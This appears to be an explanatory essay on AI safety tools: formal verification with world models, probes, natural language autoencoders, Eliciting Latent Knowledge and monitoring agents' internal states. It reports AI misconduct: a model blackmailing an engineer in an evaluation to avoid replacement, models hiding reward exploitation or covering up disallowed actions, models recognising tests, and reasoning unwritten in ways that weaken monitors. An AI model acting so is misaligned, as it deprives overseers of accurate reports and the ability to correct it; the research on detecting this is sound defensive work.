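The AI itself can remain an unreadable network, because the verifier can check its outputs rather than its reasoning. This would avoid many of the difficulties of probing, but people would have to trust the world model instead. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore rank a learned black-box simulator near the bottom of their scale of world models. Causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and formally verified simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. Dalrymple and colleagues expect language models to write many of these world models as programs.

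A model doesn't have to predict everything precisely. If nobody can predict what a pedestrian will do, the model can include every movement the pedestrian might make, and the verifier has to show that the car's plan is safe for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend erring on the side of including too much, which they call conservative over-approximation. This makes the proof more reliable but can make it useless. On a crowded street, a car that must allow for every possible movement of every pedestrian might never be able to move.

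### When the model is not the world

The main criticism is that a proof about a model doesn't show how well the model matches the world. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that uses formal methods, states that the guarantees of these methods are "only as good as the model". Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs need fully specified rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of them.

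Critics point out that existing uses of formal verification are much narrower. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used it to check the design of a computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their proof covered every legal input to the design, but not a faulty transistor or the landing itself.

The problem is even harder in biology. Proponents have suggested proving that a machine for making DNA will not produce anything harmful. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A machine that blocks every sequence on a fixed list of pathogens is a much more realistic goal, and Dalrymple and colleagues include it among their near-term examples.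 But it would not block a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

Proponents reply that they promise less than critics claim. Martinez Suñe, responding to Dickson, points out that the proposal doesn't require a zero failure rate, since a specification can allow a small probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the certificate can account for uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in the real world with a probability of at least $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$, by the same arithmetic as for errors in long rollouts. The calculation is sound, but $\varepsilon$ has to be established for the states that the AI's own plans lead to. In the chess game, a sample of random transitions could have suggested an error rate of zero. Planning may even make model errors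 more likely, since a planner favors states that the model rates as good, including those it rates wrongly.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can only carry out dangerous and complicated plans if it can predict their effects reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a good reason to think accurate prediction is possible, but it doesn't show that people could write down or audit such a model. They doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest listing possible behaviours instead.

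Dalrymple and colleagues' most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage over an informal argument. But a road test can reveal a hazard nobody thought to include in a model, although it provides little evidence about conditions it didn't cover. Their design for a driverless car includes monitors that check the model's assumptions during a drive and switch to a backup system if an assumption fails.

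Much of the remaining dispute is about modeling people. A critic responding to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by supporters of the proposal, asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology well enough to prove that an AI will not exploit it. Another passage in the discussion calls the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". The same passage recommends monitoring AI systems as they run, but adds that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That isn't quite fair, because the guarantee depends on assumptions that monitors can check.

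The two sides disagree less about software. One participant who thought most of the proposal was at a very early stage still expected AI to help secure computer systems. Hatfield-Dodds also supports formally verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. A program and its rules are already formal objects, so there is much less of the outside world to model.

### Formal guarantees in 2026

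*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research topic but notes that they "remain challenging to construct". *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It predicts that AI coding agents will make verification cheaper and more widely usable, but acknowledges that verification can't remove every risk.

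Researchers have already turned a learned algorithm into code and proved the code correct, though only on a toy problem. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, describes a tool that extracted the algorithm from a neural network trained to add numbers and wrote it as Python code. The team then used Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training examples. The guarantee covers only the extracted code, so a system has to run that code in place of the original network. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* explains that this may not work for everything a network can do, just as a physicist can usually program a method for steering a rocket but not the method their own brain uses to recognise their mother.

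Making proofs easier to produce would also leave the problem of stating the right thing to prove. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two language models on 303 logic problems that they had to translate into formal language. Sometimes a model changed a premise or substituted one predicate for another. A correct proof of the altered problem may not answer the original question. The study had only 29 unfaithful translations to analyse, and its automated judge missed some others, so it doesn't establish how common they are. But it does show that the safety specification needs to be checked separately from the proof.

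*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any fixed, sound verification system cannot certify some cases, because those cases contain more information than its axioms can capture. More computing power would not help. This theoretical limit rules out a universal verifier, but it matters less to engineers who can design a system to be simple enough to verify.

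Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that an agent with an incomplete model keep checking it against the real environment as it learns. Most verification assumes the model is finished. The proposed "foundation world models" would be reusable across tasks and would include an estimate of how reliable each part is.

Delgrange's example is a delivery robot that has learned to work in the main corridor of a warehouse. It discovers a shortcut that it has rarely used, and its model predicts that the route is safe because the robot has never encountered a forklift there. A verifier that relied on the model would approve the shortcut. Delgrange's verifier would mark it as uncertified because the robot has too little data about it, and could send the robot to collect more. It would also reject any new behavior that was not an improvement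 under every model consistent with the data so far.

If a corridor were blocked, a language model would write a new program describing the changed warehouse. The verifier would search for cases in which the program violates the specification and return them so that the program could be corrected. This resembles the repair loop for code world models, but adds proofs to the sampled tests.

The approach addresses the weakness that the chess game exposed, because it treats rarely visited states as unknown instead of assuming that the model is right about them. The drawback is that the robot would have to avoid a safe shortcut until it had enough evidence. Delgrange's paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. According to the paper, current estimates of a model's error tend to be too pessimistic, and they often assume that the agent has explored everywhere or that its data will not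 change.

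## What safety needs from a readable state, and what language models offer today

Delgrange's verifier has to decide whether a robot may take an unfamiliar shortcut. An AI agent on a company's servers raises the same kind of decision in a world that nobody has fully modelled. Suppose the company asks the agent to free up disk space, and the agent is about to delete a folder. A reading of the agent's state, taken from the network's activations or from a written record kept beside the network, could help a person or an automatic check decide whether to allow the deletion. Either kind of reading has to meet several requirements, and failing any one of them can be enough to let a harmful deletion through.

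### What a reading has to do

The deletion is harmless if another copy of the folder exists. A state could correctly record the folder's size, age and owner and still allow the only copy to be deleted, because it doesn't record whether there are others. In a written state, someone has to add a variable for other copies and connect it to a reliable source. A learned state includes this fact only if training led the network to represent it; Kim and colleagues' robot, for example, did not represent the temperature of the wax. Someone must then think to look for the fact, or use a tool that can find it without being told what to look for.

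The reading also has to match what the system acts on. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Their analysis indicates that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied more on that number than on the tool's result. A written log of tool results would have contained 492, so it wouldn't have matched what the model acted on. A written state meets this requirement only if the system chooses its actions from that state alone, or if a separate check blocks actions that conflict with it. To test a reading of a learned state, researchers have to edit the activations and see whether the system's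 choice changes as predicted.

Harmful actions are rare, so people need to know how often a reading is wrong. Suppose that one deletion in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 95% of harmful deletions but also raises an alarm for 1% of harmless ones. The probability that an alarm is real is then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.009$$

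More than 99% of the alarms would be false, and staff would probably stop investigating them. Both error rates must also hold on the unusual inputs where harm tends to occur. For a learned state, this takes labelled examples of unusual situations, which are the hardest to collect. A written state needs tests on the situations that the agent's own plans lead to, since a program can pass tests on random samples and still lack a rule that matters.

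Developers often retrain their models, so a reading has to stay accurate after retraining. Further training can change the direction a probe relies on, so developers have to test the probe again after each update. A written state keeps its variable names, but the values can stop matching what the names describe. If the agent itself fills in a field called `backup_verified`, training that rewards speed could lead it to enter "yes" before checking. Rewarding a network for producing readings that its monitor scores well can also make those readings less reliable.

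Timing matters because a deletion takes a second. A monitor that needs a minute can help investigators afterwards but can't stop the action unless the agent waits for it. Linear probes are fast enough, since they only compute weighted sums. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that its probes are efficient enough to detect reward hacking in real time. Reward hacking is when a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. A program can look up a written variable even faster, but the value is only as current as its last update.

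Finally, the person approving the deletion has to understand the reading. An alert that feature 4,117 is active doesn't help them, and neither does a correct log with 40,000 entries. A learned state has to be translated into terms people use, and a written one has to be organised so that they can find the entries that matter. But people may find a report easy to understand simply because it matches what they expected.

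### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this danger. In its example, an AI operates a vault that holds a diamond. A network called the predictor takes camera images and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for plans whose predicted video shows the diamond still in place.

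A powerful search might find a plan that fools the camera, such as leaving a picture of the diamond in front of the lens while a thief takes the real one. To predict the video, the predictor may have to represent the theft. Its developers therefore train a second network, the reporter, which receives the predictor's activations and a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the training answers by watching the video and working out what happened.

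At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator reports what the predictor represents, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the evidence.

| What happens | Camera shows | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief takes the diamond in view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
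| Thief takes the diamond behind a picture of it | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The two reporters agree whenever people can judge the case correctly. If people label the third case, the label is wrong and favours the human simulator. More careful labelling lets people judge more cases correctly, but a more capable predictor could represent facts that even the best investigators would miss.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for changes to the training that would favour the direct translator, and for a case that would defeat each change. They considered rewarding simpler reporters, but translation may take a more complex program than imitating a person if the predictor represents the world in very different terms from people. Rewarding faster reporters has a similar weakness, because translation could also be slower than imitation. They found no method that worked in every case they could imagine.

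The Othello probes avoid the problem because an ordinary program replays the game and supplies the true board. A written state can still have the problem. If the vault's software sets `diamond_present` from the same camera, the picture makes that variable wrong too.

Later researchers have tried to do without human labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, as truth should. What a person would believe also has this property, so consistency alone can't rule out a human simulator.

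Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models to answer wrongly whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers usually still recovered the right answer, though less reliably on questions harder than those used to train the probes. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew all the answers and had created the false ones themselves, whereas the diamond problem concerns facts that nobody can label.

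ARC has since changed its approach. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by one of its researchers, describes a method called mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good for the wrong reasons, as the picture of the diamond does. According to the post, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

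Most of the current work tries to estimate from a network's weights how often it would fail catastrophically, without waiting for a failure to turn up in a test. One of ARC's algorithms estimates a network's average output,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\big[f_\theta(x)\big]$$

where $f_\theta$ is a simple network with weights $\theta$ and the inputs $x$ are random numbers from a bell curve. The algorithm follows the statistics of the inputs through one layer after another instead of running the network on samples. Averaged over random weights, it is more efficient than sampling. Trained weights are harder because training puts structure into them, and the researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find that structure and use it.

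The post also gives a reason to doubt that anyone can always read a finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled like that, no probe would be reliable. ARC therefore wants to watch the structure form during training, but none of this work can yet show whether the diamond is in the vault.

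### A map that the model does not use

In ordinary use of a language model, no rulebook supplies the true state, so a reading is hard to check. Researchers can get around this by describing a small artificial world in the prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words such as "city" and "wing" on a hidden grid or line of 16 or 25 positions. A model saw only the list of words visited on a random walk between neighbouring positions. Earlier work had found that once a model has read enough of such a list, its activations for the words reflect the hidden layout.

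One measure of this compares neighbours with all pairs. If $h_i$ is the average activation vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbouring words and 0 otherwise, the normalised Dirichlet energy is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}$$

For three words in a line, $E$ is 2/3 if all the vectors are equally far apart. If the vectors are evenly spaced in order along a straight line, the squared distances are 1, 1 and 4, and $E$ falls to 1/3. A low value means the activations contain something like a map.

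Lepori and colleagues then tested whether four open-weight models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, could use the map. Each prompt gave the list, about ten examples of a rule, such as moving each word two positions down the grid, and a new word to apply it to. On the 4-by-4 grid, the models were right about 40% of the time. For a one-position move, a model could score 33% by repeating any neighbour seen in the list. When the researchers wrote out each word's coordinates in the prompt instead, some models scored above 75%. The models could therefore learn the rule from examples, but they did much better with a written state than with the one in their activations.

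Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if people can decode it but it doesn't affect the model's response. Their evidence is indirect because they didn't edit the map. They found that the same words reflected the layout less well in the examples of the rule, so the map had largely not carried over to where the model needed it.

Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines but failed on grids, even though they could reason in writing before answering. With written coordinates, both Gemini models tested made almost no mistakes. Today's models are much stronger, so these scores are a poor guide to what they can do. The experiment is more useful as a warning that a high score for a decoded state doesn't mean the model can act on that state.

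Worked examples can change this. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, used grids of fruit names. If one row runs lime, plum, fig, pear, moving two positions right turns "lime" into "fig". Before the test, they showed the model up to 32 worked examples, each with the fruits in new positions, so it could not copy the answer but could learn how to use a map of the grid. Accuracy rose in all nine models. Lepori and colleagues had also added solved examples, without success, but theirs kept every word in the same position.

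The demonstrations didn't improve the map, since a linear probe recovered which fruits were neighbours about equally well with or without them. To test whether the model used the map more, Matsutani and colleagues erased the probe's directions from the activations and, for comparison, erased the same number of random directions. Erasing the probe's directions did more damage than erasing random ones, and this difference was larger when the model had seen demonstrations. The researchers describe the model's use of the map as partial, and part of the gain in accuracy came from shortcuts such as eliminating candidates.

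The probe's accuracy was therefore nearly the same in a model that hardly used the map and in one that used it more. The demonstrations also shifted the activations in a direction nearly perpendicular to the directions the probe used. A probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them, even though the fruits, the grid and the question were identical. An error rate measured with one style of prompt may therefore be useless for another, which is a serious problem for anyone monitoring agents whose prompts keep changing.

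### Translating activations into text

A probe tests for a property that researchers chose beforehand. Newer tools are language models trained to describe activations in words. *LatentQA* introduced a decoder that answers open-ended questions about activations. Researchers trained it on examples for which they could construct an answer. Such decoders are now called activation oracles.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could move their scores up or down by about 10%. When asked why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. An oracle can use the question to produce a plausible answer, whatever the activations contain.

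Their own tool, the natural language autoencoder, asks no question. A copy of the language model, the verbaliser, turns one activation vector $h$ into a few short paragraphs. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the vector as $\hat h$. As Anthropic explains, nobody can check directly whether a description of an activation is right, so training scores it by how well the vector can be rebuilt. If $\bar h$ is the average vector, the score is

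$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the text is no better than always guessing the average. The finished tools score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text misses 20% to 40% of the variation, which could include facts relevant to harm.

The tool has been useful for generating ideas. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. Its descriptions mentioned Russian well before any plausible clue appeared in the prompt, as if the model had classed the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that they probably would not have thought to look for, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

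They also edited descriptions to test whether their contents affect the model's behaviour. When the model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to one about a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the activations. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and some of the results were garbled.

Many of the descriptions' specific claims are false. The descriptions sometimes contain quotations that aren't in the prompt or refer to a historical figure who doesn't appear in it. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims only because they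 had the prompt. They have no such check for claims about what the model is planning, which are the claims safety work needs most.

The verbaliser can be compared to the human simulator because it starts out producing plausible accounts. Before the main training, it learns from another Claude model's summaries of what a language model would attend to in a text. Scoring by reconstruction discourages accounts that are merely plausible, because they should produce the wrong vector, but this pressure is weak. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the results were too noisy to test claims one by one.

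Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the tool on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. An AI investigator with the tool could find the underlying cause without access to the training data. Giving the investigator features from a sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained traces of the hidden behaviour, and its descriptions may have come partly from those weights rather than from the activations.

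The tool is practical only for investigations and spot checks because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation vector. Covering a whole transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical, and an agent's transcript can be much longer. The Jacobian lens needs less compute, using one linear map per layer to list the concepts a model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present it as preliminary work.

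### Whether the model takes its situation to be a test

Developers test a model's behaviour before releasing it. If the model represents the situation as a test, good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Some models write that the situation may be a test, but a model could represent it as one without writing so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such cases in 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. From each transcript they sampled 50 random tokens of the model's response, translated the activations at those tokens into text, and had a language model judge whether the text described the situation as a test. They flagged a transcript if it received at least one positive judgement. The judge agreed with human graders on 97% of 186 descriptions.

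| | Flagged by the translated activations |
|---|---|
| Real coding sessions, as a control | 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) |
| Evaluations with more than 5% of transcripts flagged | 10 of 16 |
| Of those ten, evaluations in which no transcript mentioned a test | 7 |

Both flagged coding sessions turned out to be about designing evaluations, so the flags were understandable mistakes. But two out of 50 is a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with slightly more than 5% flagged is therefore hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Taking 50 tokens also magnifies small errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake would be

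$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

Better evidence comes from experiments that should change the reading in a known direction. When the researchers changed the model's activations by adding a vector that represents being tested, the share of flagged transcripts rose in all six evaluations they tried. Subtracting the vector lowered the share. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the share or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations, although some differences were small enough to be noise. The reading seems to track something about whether the model treats its situation as a test.

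Translating activations into text can also miss obvious cases. In one evaluation, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Its written reasoning mentioned a test more often than the translated activations did, partly because only 50 random tokens were translated, and in a long response these rarely include the relevant sentence. But even the tokens next to that sentence showed no sign of a test when translated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the translations to compare evaluations, and warn that flagging 20% of transcripts doesn't mean the model has a 20% belief that it is being tested.

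### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had shifted substantially towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and finding out why often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also wants to catch such behaviour as it happens and to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

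Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly solving problems that matter for safety and measuring progress by experiment. Both teams are among the best placed to pursue complete explanation, and both have stopped making it their main goal, though neither has shown that it is impossible.

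Monitoring activations is also becoming more urgent because the usual alternative, reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, may be getting less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

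An unreliable monitor can still be worth adding to other checks. If a review of written reasoning misses 10% of harmful actions and an activation monitor misses half, the two together miss 5%, provided they fail independently. Their failures may be at least partly independent, because a model that reasons without writing anything down would defeat the review but not necessarily the monitor. Nobody can yet measure how independent they are, because that would require a large collection of real harmful actions for which investigators had established what the model represented at the time.
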